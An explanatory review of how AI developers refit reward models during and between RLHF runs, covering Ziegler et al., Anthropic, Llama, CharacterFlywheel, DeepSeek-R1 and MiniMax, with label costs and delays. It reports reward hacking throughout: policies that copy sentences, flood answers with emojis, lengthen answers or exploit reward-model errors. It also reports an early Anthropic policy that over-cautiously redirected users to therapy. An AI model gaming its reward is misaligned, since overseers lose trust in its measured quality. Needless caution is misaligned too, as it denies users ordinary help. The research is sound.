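The researchers spaced the refits evenly by number of labels, so the refits were also more frequent at the beginning. If they divided the later labels into twenty equal parts, the first refit came after about 51,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. The policy then trained against a fixed reward model for the remaining 450,000 episodes, more than a fifth of the run.

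If labelers fell behind the schedule, training paused until they caught up. To make pauses less likely, the system always kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for an answer. It then needed each label only after the schedule had risen by another 1,000 labels, which in the example takes about 20,000 episodes at the start of the run. The drawback is that the labels describe a slightly older policy.

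### Online against offline labels

For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained policies on the same number of labels, all collected on the starting model's answers before reinforcement learning began. They generated answers from both policies for 1,024 prompts per task, and three labelers judged the answers to each prompt by majority vote.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
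|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh labels made no detectable difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is because style needs very little data, and quadrupling the offline labels to 20,000 changed almost nothing. The KL penalty may also explain the result. The researchers continually adjusted the penalty on these tasks to hold the policy at 10 nats from its starting point for sentiment and 6 for description. A policy that stays this close gives answers much like the ones people labelled at the start. For summaries, they used a fixed penalty coefficient with no target distance, so those policies could drift further.

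The summarisation results favour online labels, but they are less certain than they look. Ziegler and colleagues give the online policy's share on Reddit posts as 71% in their introduction and 64% in their results table, without explaining the difference. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is only about 1.5 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how much the policy would vary between training runs, and the researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labels.

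In another of their comparisons, on Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%. The extra labels are unlikely to have done harm, so chance differences between runs can probably produce a gap almost as large as the one between online and offline.

ROUGE, an automatic measure of the overlap between a summary and a human-written one, is no more decisive. On news articles, the online policy averaged 28.7 and the offline policy 25.6, but an online policy with only 15,000 labels reached 29.6. On Reddit posts, the gap was about 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the three-point gap on news may be largely noise. Human evaluators preferred the online policy on both datasets, and the researchers noticed that the offline Reddit policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. Fresh labels probably helped, but this experiment cannot establish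 by how much.

The comparison also leaves out offline labelling's main practical advantage, which is that it allows time to check the labels. Ziegler and colleagues at first believed online collection would be crucial, so they had Scale return even the offline labels quickly. The test of freshness is fair because both sets of labels came through the same hurried process, but a laboratory choosing between the two methods would want to know how fresh labels compare with older, checked ones.

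### Why the researchers gave up online collection

Despite the summarisation results, Ziegler and colleagues decided against collecting labels this way in future. They had three complaints.

The software was complicated because labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning had to run as one distributed system, and a bug in any part would break the whole training process. Some of this complexity came from building such a system early, with an outside company's labelers inside the training loop, and better tools can reduce it. But the method itself makes the parts depend on each other, because a faulty reward model trains the policy badly, and that policy then generates the answers that people label next.

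Machine-learning problems were also hard to diagnose, because the researchers could not easily change one component while holding the others fixed. To find a fault, they often had to switch to offline training, for example by training a reward model on its own, and then switch back. This difficulty comes mostly from training the two models together, rather than from anything specific to 2019. When the reward model and the policy both change, a fall in quality can come from either, and rerunning one with a different setting changes the data that the other receives. Researchers can replay part of a run from saved labels and checkpoints, but only with the answers that the original policy gave.

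Ziegler and colleagues thought the third complaint, quality control, limited their results most. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same work, labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the system generated an answer. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The researchers often discovered that label quality had declined only after a run had ended, sometimes well after.

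The half-hour turnaround was specific to this arrangement with freelance labelers. Scale's screening of them caused a subtler problem. Scale mixed real questions with benchmark questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and removed people who did poorly on the benchmarks. The benchmark answers came from the starting language model, so the benchmarks at first looked just like the real questions, but as the policy changed, a labeler could in principle tell them apart. The benchmarks also tested even honest labelers on a kind of answer that the policy no longer gave. Any system that labels a changing policy's answers will have this problem, unless trusted people keep writing new benchmarks during the run.

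Human agreement was low to begin with. Two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher and a labeler agreed on Reddit summaries 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, but 46% according to its main text.

In the most serious failure, which nobody caught during training, the summarisation policies learned to copy. With 60,000 online labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers liked this so much that they preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summary, 55% and 60% of the time respectively. The researchers disagreed, and considered the human-written summaries accurate and better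 at conveying the overall message.

Copying did help accuracy, because copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they judged 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. But the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and did not discourage copying, and a labeler could work very fast by checking only whether a summary was copied.

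Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect and penalise the copying because online collection made quality control harder. That seems right about the detection, but the preference for copying came from the instructions and the labelers' shortcuts, and the same people would presumably have favoured copied summaries in an offline batch. Refitting the reward model 19 times could not help, because each refit trained it on the same preference. The labelers' preference also means that the 64% and 65% in the table partly measure how well each policy suited people who rewarded copying. A pause between batches would have given the researchers a chance to read the summaries and rewrite the instructions.

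People who watch a run as it happens could catch problems early, but in one run the labelers had no way to stop it. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while still keeping the policy close to natural language. Because labelers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest that labelers should have had a way to halt the run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

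### Sharing one network, and the move to batches

Ziegler and colleagues also tried combining the policy and the reward model in one network with separate output layers, so that the two could share most of their computation. They also hoped that reinforcement learning would improve the network's internal representations and help keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it.

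Several attempts to share parameters between the policy and the reward model failed because the two tasks had such unequal amounts of data. The policy had 2 million episodes and the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, or more than 30 episodes per label. To keep the shared network good at predicting preferences, the researchers had to train on the same labels many times, and it overfitted. Ibarz and colleagues had also tried sharing parameters in their Atari agents and reported no significant improvement. The imbalance remains wherever rollouts are much easier to obtain than labels. Continuous training is still possible in these cases, because using two separate networks avoids the problem, though it requires more computation.

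Ziegler and colleagues recommended that future work retrain the reward model periodically, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far, which they called batched data collection. With this schedule, researchers have time to check labels, can debug each component separately, and can more easily use standard techniques for choosing the most informative answers to label.

The recommendation was an engineering judgement that the researchers did not test against their online system. As evidence that batches work about as well, they cited *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), which trained small question-answering models and found that the number of dialogues collected between updates made little difference. Those models learned directly from a teacher's feedback on whether each answer was correct, without a learned reward model. The experiment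 therefore could not show the main risk of waiting for the next batch, which is that the policy exploits the reward model in the meantime.

OpenAI's next summarisation project used large batches. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that its labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. They chose between two summaries instead of four, which makes agreement by chance twice as likely. The researchers had also begun training labelers closely and answering their questions in a shared chat room, so the better labels cannot be attributed to batching alone.

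## What laboratories have reported doing since 2020

In nearly every published account, the reward model stays fixed while a policy trains against it. Several of those accounts, including Anthropic's and Meta's accounts of large chat models, also describe retraining the reward model periodically between runs. There is much less public evidence that any large laboratory trains its reward model continuously.

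### Batches and weekly rounds

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues retrained their models after each large batch of comparisons, using all the labels collected so far. The InstructGPT researchers described a similar loop that a developer could repeat indefinitely. In practice, most of their comparisons covered answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so their reward model had little direct training data on the answers it would have to score late in a run.

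Anthropic shortened the loop of collecting human preferences and retraining its models to about a week, and ran it for about five weeks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers added these choices to their existing data, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those reward models. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, the researchers gave crowdworkers access to several snapshots from different rounds at the same time.

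The weekly rounds produced 22,000 comparisons, on top of about 140,000 from earlier stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the weekly rounds to one trained only on the older labels. But the preferred policy's dataset was also about 20% larger, and its training settings were better, including a reward model that could process twice as much of the conversation.

Anthropic's researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison with two datasets of about 44,000 labels each and identical settings. One dataset contained only labels on the original model's answers. The other was an even mixture of those labels, labels from the weekly rounds, and labels on answers that an early reward model had picked from a larger sample. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Dataset size can't explain this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the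 weekly rounds, because the answers picked by the reward model were also better than the original model's. The researchers also thought that their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of freshness.

Even the final reward model, which was trained on all the data, was less accurate on newer answers. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the original model, 70% from the sampling stage and 67% from the weekly rounds. Good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, so developers should expect accuracy to decline as the policy improves, even if they refit the reward model every week.

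Earlier in the project, Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. To collect labels on harmful behaviour, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two responses. The conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, and the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful refusal. Weekly refits would not have solved this, because new labels collected under the same instructions would have had the same gap. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

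Meta ran the loop on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches, and five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round of tuning, Meta's researchers collected comparisons of the latest version's answers, because they expected distribution shift to reduce the reward model's accuracy quickly. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model, because the researchers reasoned that a reward model that lacks some of the chat model's knowledge may give high scores to invented facts.

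*Llama 2* reports no version trained against an out-of-date reward model, so the benefit of the refits is unknown. The reward models became more accurate as weekly batches accumulated, but each batch made the dataset both larger and fresher, so the improvement cannot be attributed to fresher data alone. The final helpfulness model matched labelers' choices on only 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons. Its accuracy was 80.7% when labelers had called one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible.

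Up to the fourth version, Meta's researchers selected answers by best-of-$n$ sampling and trained the policy to imitate them, without using PPO. From then on, they applied PPO on top. In best-of-$n$ sampling, all the answers in a round came from the policy as it stood at the start of that round, so the policy could not find an error in the reward model and then exploit it over thousands of updates. The third version learned only from the second version's best answers and got worse at writing rhymes, which refitting the reward model did not prevent. Later versions also learned from the best answers of all earlier rounds, which fixed the problem.

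*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. Meta trained its reward model on all available preference labels but used only the latest batches to update the policy with DPO. The reward model selected good answers for fine-tuning, as in the early versions of Llama 2. Meta also used reward models to remove mathematical solutions with faulty intermediate steps. The policy has fewer chances to exploit a learned judge that filters data, but the judge's mistakes can still harm training. When the researchers kept only code examples that an earlier Llama model had rated perfect on correctness and style, benchmark results initially got worse because the filter had removed too many of the hard problems.

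### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

*Llama 2* warned of falling accuracy without measuring it, but a later Meta project did measure it. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe fifteen versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people chatted. For each version, the researchers gathered conversations with the current model, had annotators compare responses, trained new reward models, and then trained a new chat model. Each new chat model started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 checkpoint, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting the policy is the most reliable choice.

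They then tested successive reward models on successive batches of labels. Each row below is a reward model trained on all the labels up to that month in 2024. Each column shows how often it agreed with annotators judging the last response in a recorded conversation.

| Newest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
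| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Nie and colleagues reported that a month-old reward model had lost most of its advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Refitting the model restored that advantage without hurting accuracy on older batches. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy on future batches was only 50% to 55%, and refitting raised it to between 63% and 67%. The researchers credit the lack of conflict between old and new labels to annotation guidelines that they hardly changed.

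This is the most direct published evidence that a production reward model becomes less accurate on newer data, but the decline doesn't look gradual. The September model did no worse on December's batch than on October's. If slow changes in the policy were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Something specific to each batch, perhaps the mix of prompts or a new product feature, may explain much of the drop. Refitting the reward model helps in either case, but the table doesn't show how much of the problem comes from reinforcement learning.

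Refitting reward models between versions did not prevent overoptimisation within a version. Before each release, Nie and colleagues checked how often their reward models scored the new version's response above the old version's. They used one reward model for internal conversations and another for public ones. For the twelfth version, this win rate reached 70.7% on public conversations but fell to 43.7% on internal ones. In a week-long test with real users, the share of people who engaged barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The responses also contained many more emojis.

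After that, the researchers treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. Engagement rose again in the next three versions. The rule is based on eight public releases, one of which clearly failed, and the researchers changed their annotation guidelines and data mix at the same time, so 65% is better read as a rule of thumb than a measured limit.

One of their experiments separates the effect of fresh prompts from that of fresh labels. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained one policy on prompts from conversations with the latest model and another on prompts from conversations with older versions. The fresh prompts increased engagement per active user by 10.6%. A developer who runs a weekly loop refreshes both the prompts and the reward model, and could easily attribute gains from the prompts to the reward model.

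### Why DeepSeek limited its use of reward models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained R1-Zero, the first of two models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for 10,400 steps with rewards computed entirely by rules. A maths answer had to match the reference, code had to pass its tests, and the response had to follow a set format. The researchers chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. They also said that retraining such models takes substantial computation and complicates the training pipeline.

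In their second objection, DeepSeek's researchers assumed that a reward model for reasoning would need retraining, and they did not argue that a fixed one would work well enough. They compared it with a rule that needs no maintenance, and the rule was the easy choice for questions with checkable answers.

Avoiding reward models was harder for R1, the model meant for general use. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote poorly and sometimes mixed English with Chinese in one answer. R1's training therefore included a second reinforcement-learning stage that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule could check. That stage lasted 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400.

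The researchers used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to label pairs of answers for helpfulness. It compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers averaged the verdicts. They kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model had R1's architecture plus a reward head, and scored only the part of the response after the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, scored the whole response. *DeepSeek-R1* does not describe retraining either model.

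The researchers' published evidence for stopping early is a single chart of a policy training against the helpfulness model. The reward rises while results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, get worse, which the researchers describe as reward hacking. The pattern matches overoptimisation, but the chart does not show whether the policy's responses became less helpful. The helpfulness model was trained on questions that did not involve reasoning, so there was no particular reason for its reward to preserve programming skill. The policy could have been exploiting errors in the reward model, or it could have been losing programming skill while becoming more helpful, as the reward model correctly measured. Fresh helpfulness labels would help only in the first case. A chart of human preferences over the same training steps would distinguish the two, but the researchers did not publish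 one, and their helpfulness labels came from DeepSeek-V3.

The released model seems to have avoided the problem. Over the whole second stage, its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended questions. The ArenaHard gain probably overstates the improvement in helpfulness, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's judging instructions.

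The published settings allow a rough estimate of how much training a refit would add. One pass over 66,000 pairs, in batches of 256, takes about 258 updates on 132,000 answers. If the batch size carried over from the first stage, the 400 preference steps used about 205,000 answers. Refitting the reward model once would therefore have meant training on about two-thirds as many answers as the preference steps used, though each was at most a quarter of the maximum length the policy could write. It would also have required generating and judging new pairs. This is substantial extra work for 400 steps but a small part of the whole project, so complexity was probably the more serious objection.

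DeepSeek refused to let a policy optimise against a learned judge for thousands of steps, but it was willing to use one to select data once. When its researchers assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples for supervised training, they used DeepSeek-V3 to judge some of the answers against references.

### Changing the reward during a run

MiniMax, another Chinese company, comes closest of these laboratories to reporting continuous training, but its description is too vague to show whether it did this. For *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its researchers began with tasks that rules could check and gradually mixed in general ones. For the general tasks, they used a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its judgement. On open-ended prompts, this model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1.

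One reward model gave longer answers higher scores even when their reasoning was no better. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers tried to remove this bias by using answers of more varied length, adding examples designed to fool the reward model, and changing its architecture. These precautions frequently failed once reinforcement learning began, so the researchers monitored answer length during the run. If the policy's answers grew longer without any gain in task success, they immediately recalibrated the reward model. They also clipped and normalised the rewards to limit the effect of extreme values.

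*MiniMax-M1* does not define recalibration. It could mean training the reward model on new labels, which would be continuous training of an irregular kind. It could also mean rewriting the judge's instructions, or correcting its scores without touching its parameters. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) sets out a method of the last sort. It treats each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends on some characteristic $c$, such as length:

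$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(c(x))$$

The method compares two answers by estimating how much of the gap between their scores comes from $b$ and subtracting that amount. Suppose an 800-word answer scores 3.0, a 300-word answer scores 2.5, and the estimated bias is 0.2 points per 100 words. The longer answer gains 1.0 point from its extra 500 words, so the corrected margin is −0.5 and the shorter answer ranks higher. This correction needs no new preference labels or retraining, but it removes only a bias that somebody has already identified. If MiniMax did something similar, its reward model stayed the same and only the correction changed. Whichever method it used, a length monitor would not have detected a policy exploiting flattery or false confidence.

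Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a clearer exception, because its developers update an AI judge from checkable answers while the policy trains.

Companies with many users can also update the policy often without updating a reward model. Cursor, whose code editor suggests edits as programmers type, described doing this in 2025. It rewards its suggestion model according to whether users accept or reject each suggestion, and needs about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. User behaviour supplies the reward directly, so there is no learned reward model to keep up to date. This works when each response gets a quick and fairly unambiguous reaction, so it suits conversation less well. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether users would continue chatting or react with an emoji, and found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used two of these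 signals to select training data, and left their use in reinforcement learning as an open question.

The table below summarises what each developer has reported. Few reports state outright that the reward model's parameters stayed constant during a run. For most, this is inferred from the order of the steps they describe.

| System | Reward model during a run | Reward model between runs |
|---|---|---|
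| OpenAI's summariser (2020) | Fixed | Refits on all labels after large batches |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Fixed | Repeatable loop, but few labels on the final policies |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Fixed | Roughly weekly refits for about five weeks |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Fixed | Refits as weekly labels arrived |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Used for selecting data, not in reinforcement learning | Six rounds, using all labels to date |
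| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Fixed, and active only in the last 400 steps | No refit reported |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | Recalibration when answers grew too long, by an unspecified method | No schedule reported |
| CharacterFlywheel (2024–2025 models) | Fixed | Refits before new versions |
| Cursor's suggestion model (2025) | None; users' actions supply the reward | None; only the policy changes |

### What makes a fixed reward model tolerable

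Developers who leave the reward model alone during a run rely on other ways to limit the damage from its errors.

The KL penalty is the most common, though the published coefficients are often too small to do much. Anthropic's researchers found that for much of training the reward score rises roughly in proportion to $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They explain this with a series expansion. For a small change in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence changes in proportion to its square. If the score is $ad$, the policy maximises

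$$ad - \beta d^2$$

which peaks at $d = a/2\beta$. Take $a = 0.2$ for illustration. With Anthropic's $\beta$ of 0.001, the peak is at $d = 100$, or 10,000 nats, whereas its policies typically moved less than 100. To hold the policy at 100 nats, $\beta$ would have to be 0.01. The straight line doesn't continue that far in reality, but the gap is large enough to explain why the researchers doubted that they needed the penalty at all.

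DeepSeek used the same coefficient and, much as in *DeepSeekMath*, reset the reference model to the latest policy every 400 steps. This lets the policy move further from where it started, which is useful when a reliable rule determines the reward but risky when a flawed reward model does. A larger coefficient and a fixed reference would be safer, but the penalty does not distinguish changes that improve the answers from changes that exploit an error in the reward model. Once the remaining improvements are further from the reference than the first serious errors, no coefficient allows the improvements while preventing the policy from exploiting those errors.

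Early stopping also requires a measure of quality independent of the reward model. DeepSeek had a programming benchmark, and Meta had tests on real users, which revealed the problem with the twelfth version only after the model was released to the public. A single stopping point may not suit every ability. Anthropic's researchers found one policy that had trained too long on harmlessness and not long enough on helpfulness. A developer who stops early also gives up whatever further training might have achieved. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges this drawback. Its researchers ran only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable reward, and they call scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.

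A developer can also train several reward models and trust answers less when the models disagree. A simple version replaces the score with $\bar r - \lambda s$, where $\bar r$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation among the models, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In small experiments, Wolf and colleagues found some support for combining reward models, provided the individual models were large enough. None of the laboratory reports above describes training a policy with an uncertainty penalty, but two of them show what developers can learn from such disagreement.

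Anthropic's researchers split their labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against only one of them. The two models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for optimisation gave increasingly higher scores than the other. In Meta's case, the twelfth version's two win rates averaged 57.2%, which would have looked fine, so the problem was visible only in the gap between them.

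Disagreement between reward models can reveal only the errors they don't share. Anthropic's two reward models were trained on labels from the same crowdworkers, and the researchers warned that both might fail in the same way. If labelers reward copied sentences, as they did in OpenAI's 2019 system, every model trained on their labels will score copying highly, and the penalty for disagreement will be close to zero. The penalty can also stay small when the policy starts producing a kind of answer that none of the reward models was trained on, because they may all make the same error in scoring it. In that case, new labels for those answers could correct the models.

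Verifiable rewards replace the learned score, and they are the only substitute described here that has supported thousands of training steps without refits. Their coverage is limited, even in mathematics and software engineering. DeepSeek and MiniMax both left mathematical proofs out of their data, which DeepSeek explained by saying that the correctness of proofs is difficult to determine. MiniMax also removed true-or-false questions, because a policy can guess the answer. Rules can reject correct answers that take an unexpected form, so MiniMax used its generative reward model, which is itself learned, for such cases. Software engineering tasks have tests, but these took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them.

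A rule-based reward also doesn't penalize flaws that the rule doesn't check for. R1-Zero received full reward for correct answers that mixed two languages, so the researchers had to add a separate reward for language consistency when they trained R1, which slightly reduced performance. They had no reliable rule for writing and open-ended advice, so they used a fixed reward model and a short training run.

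### What closed laboratories do not disclose

OpenAI withheld the training method, model size and dataset construction from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Anthropic's account of weekly updates dates from 2022 and concerns a model with 52 billion parameters. Neither is a good guide to how these companies train their models now. Both have plenty of users who could provide fresh comparisons, and Meta's results suggest a reason to refit reward models often, but it would be a guess to say that they do.

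A useful disclosure would include the number of policy updates between changes to the reward model, whether the new reward model starts from the old one's parameters, what share of the labels describe the current policy's answers, and whether people or AI judges supplied the labels. Even the more open reports omit much of this. For example, the Llama 2 paper reports that labels arrived in weekly batches, but not how many times a policy was updated against one reward model.

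The most serious omission from the published record is unsuccessful attempts. Technical reports mostly describe the pipeline that produced a released model, and none of the developers above reports trying continuous reward-model training on a large language model and abandoning it. DeepSeek's researchers gave reasons for avoiding retraining but published no experiment in which they tried it. Other laboratories may have found the method unstable, found it too expensive for the benefit, or never tried it, and their publications don't show which.

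## What continuous training costs in labels, computation and engineering

DeepSeek's researchers avoided reward models for reasoning partly because retraining one takes computation and complicates the pipeline. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* calls retraining at each iteration "computationally prohibitive" in its introduction, but doesn't give a figure. By contrast, OpenAI argues in its post on its 2019 system that refitting a reward model from scratch on all the human labels is easy, because labels are so expensive that there will never be many of them.

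Both views can be right, because they assume different amounts of data and different intervals between refits. The objection to continuous training also combines several claims, some much stronger than others: that people can't supply comparisons cheaply or quickly enough, that a second trained network needs too much memory, that repeated refits use too much computation, and that the resulting system is too hard to run.

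### The price of a comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a preference label costs $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from GPT-4. The human figure assumes 304 words per comparison, for a post and two summaries, at Google Cloud's annotation rate at the time of about $0.11 per 50 words. The GPT-4 figure covers two calls with the summaries in opposite orders, since the order can affect the verdict. At these prices, 200,000 comparisons cost $134,000 from people and about $12,000 from GPT-4. The estimate excludes annotator training and the higher pay that experts expect.

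Prices for other kinds of annotation vary widely. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid people to classify TikTok comments for hate speech and repeated the work with GPT-5.2. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives prices for sentiment labels from three crowdworkers per example, and *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives prices for annotations on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

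| Task | Human price | AI price |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two summaries (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Classifying a comment (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Sentiment labels, three per example (*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*) | £0.41 | $0.0025 on a self-hosted model, $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Crowd annotation (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*) | $0.48 | 100 to 1,000 times cheaper, by the researchers' estimate |

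Comparing two long answers takes far more work than classifying a comment. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. At £9 an hour, the rate the hate-speech researchers paid, each choice would cost about £1.05 in wages. A set of 200,000 choices would take more than 23,000 hours and cost about £210,000.

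These sums are large, but they are a weak objection to continuous training in particular, because a developer pays for 200,000 labels whether they arrive in one delivery or in thousands. The extra expense comes from keeping annotators available. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Developers have to book annotators for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and can't always postpone the work if their plans change. If a bug stops a continuous run for three days, the developer may still have to pay the annotators booked for those days.

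### Waiting for labels

Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model after every 64 simulated comparisons. With human labelers, 200,000 comparisons would mean 3,125 separate waits. If each batch took ten minutes, which is an assumption, waiting alone would take

$$3{,}125 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 31{,}250 \text{ minutes} \approx 22 \text{ days}$$

With a half-hour turnaround, as in OpenAI's 2019 system, the wait would be 65 days, and the hardware would be idle throughout. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, leaving 128 GPUs idle for 22 days costs about $133,000, roughly as much as the labels.

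Ten minutes is also optimistic for difficult comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the company hired about 80 people for its second summarisation project. If each comparison takes seven minutes, 64 of those 80 would have to be available whenever a batch arrived, and the reward model couldn't be updated until the slowest of them had finished.

A shortage of labelers is not the main cause of the delay. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers in 2019, describes a target of about 5,000 labels an hour, with each label returned within 30 minutes. At that rate, people could produce 200,000 labels in 40 hours. A system that sends out 64 comparisons and waits ten minutes for them uses only 384 labels an hour, so most of the labelers would be idle.

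Training can continue without stopping if labelling overlaps with it. The number of comparisons in progress must equal the labelling rate multiplied by the turnaround time. For the 2019 system at full speed, this is 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 comparisons, or about 39 batches of 64, so each label would reflect the policy as it was about 39 updates earlier. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 questions outstanding, or about 16 such batches.

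Asghari and colleagues' reward model received every label immediately, so their results do not show how much of the benefit would remain with a lag of 39 updates. Even with that lag, the reward model would be much more up to date than under their periodic schedule, which had an interval of 400 batches. A developer could instead use larger batches. With 640 comparisons per update, the ten-minute waits would total about two days, but the policy would get only a tenth as many corrections.

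The delay argument therefore holds for a system that stops for every batch, but it doesn't show that human labels are too slow for continuous training in general.

### Quality control in half an hour

Fast turnaround weakens quality control. Before the OpenAI project, Scale AI usually had several people answer each task independently or review one another's work. It also held each finished batch for a while before returning it, so that it could have a labeler's tasks redone if new evidence showed that the person had been careless. The half-hour limit ruled out both precautions, so only one person worked on each task before Scale returned the answer.

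The value of a second and third opinion is easy to calculate. If each labeler is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

Collecting three labels for each pair triples the price. The same money could buy single labels on three different pairs, which might improve the reward model more. However, comparing several people's labels for the same pair helps identify unreliable labelers.

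Scale had to depend more on its benchmark questions, which tended to be easier because trusted labelers had to agree on the answers. In the project on vivid description, labelers discovered that the longest of the four options was usually right. Always choosing it was accurate enough to pass the benchmarks and paid much better than reading the options. Scale noticed when an audit found lower quality and the average time per task fell. It then added benchmark questions in which the longest option was wrong.

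By then, some of those labels may already have reached OpenAI. Researchers who refit the reward model from scratch can delete a careless worker's labels before training the next one. In incremental training, the labels have already changed the reward model's parameters, and the policy has trained on the resulting scores, so the surest way to remove their influence is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the run.

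Slower collection allows more checking but doesn't guarantee good labels. The Mechanical Turk annotations in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* came back within a few hours, and the researchers then reviewed them in about five rounds, returning rejected examples to the pool. Lambert expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches in a contract, while they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. These labels would most affect a reward model at the start of training if it trained on each batch as it arrived.

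### What AI judges save and lose

An AI judge can compare a batch in seconds or minutes, which removes most of the delay, but the cost varies widely by model. At the rates in the table, and assuming about 10,000 tokens per comparison, 200,000 labels would cost about $500 from a self-hosted model and $72,000 from GPT-5.2 Pro.

The labels are less accurate on average. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports how often reward models trained on each kind of label matched people's choices in held-out data:

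| Source of the training labels | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| AI judge | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

The policies trained against these reward models were much closer in quality than the reward models themselves. Human evaluators had no preference between the two summarisation policies and only a slight one between the two helpful assistants. They judged 88% of answers from the policy trained with AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% from the other harmlessness policy. On these tasks at least, a difference of a few points in reward-model accuracy affected the policies less than one might expect.

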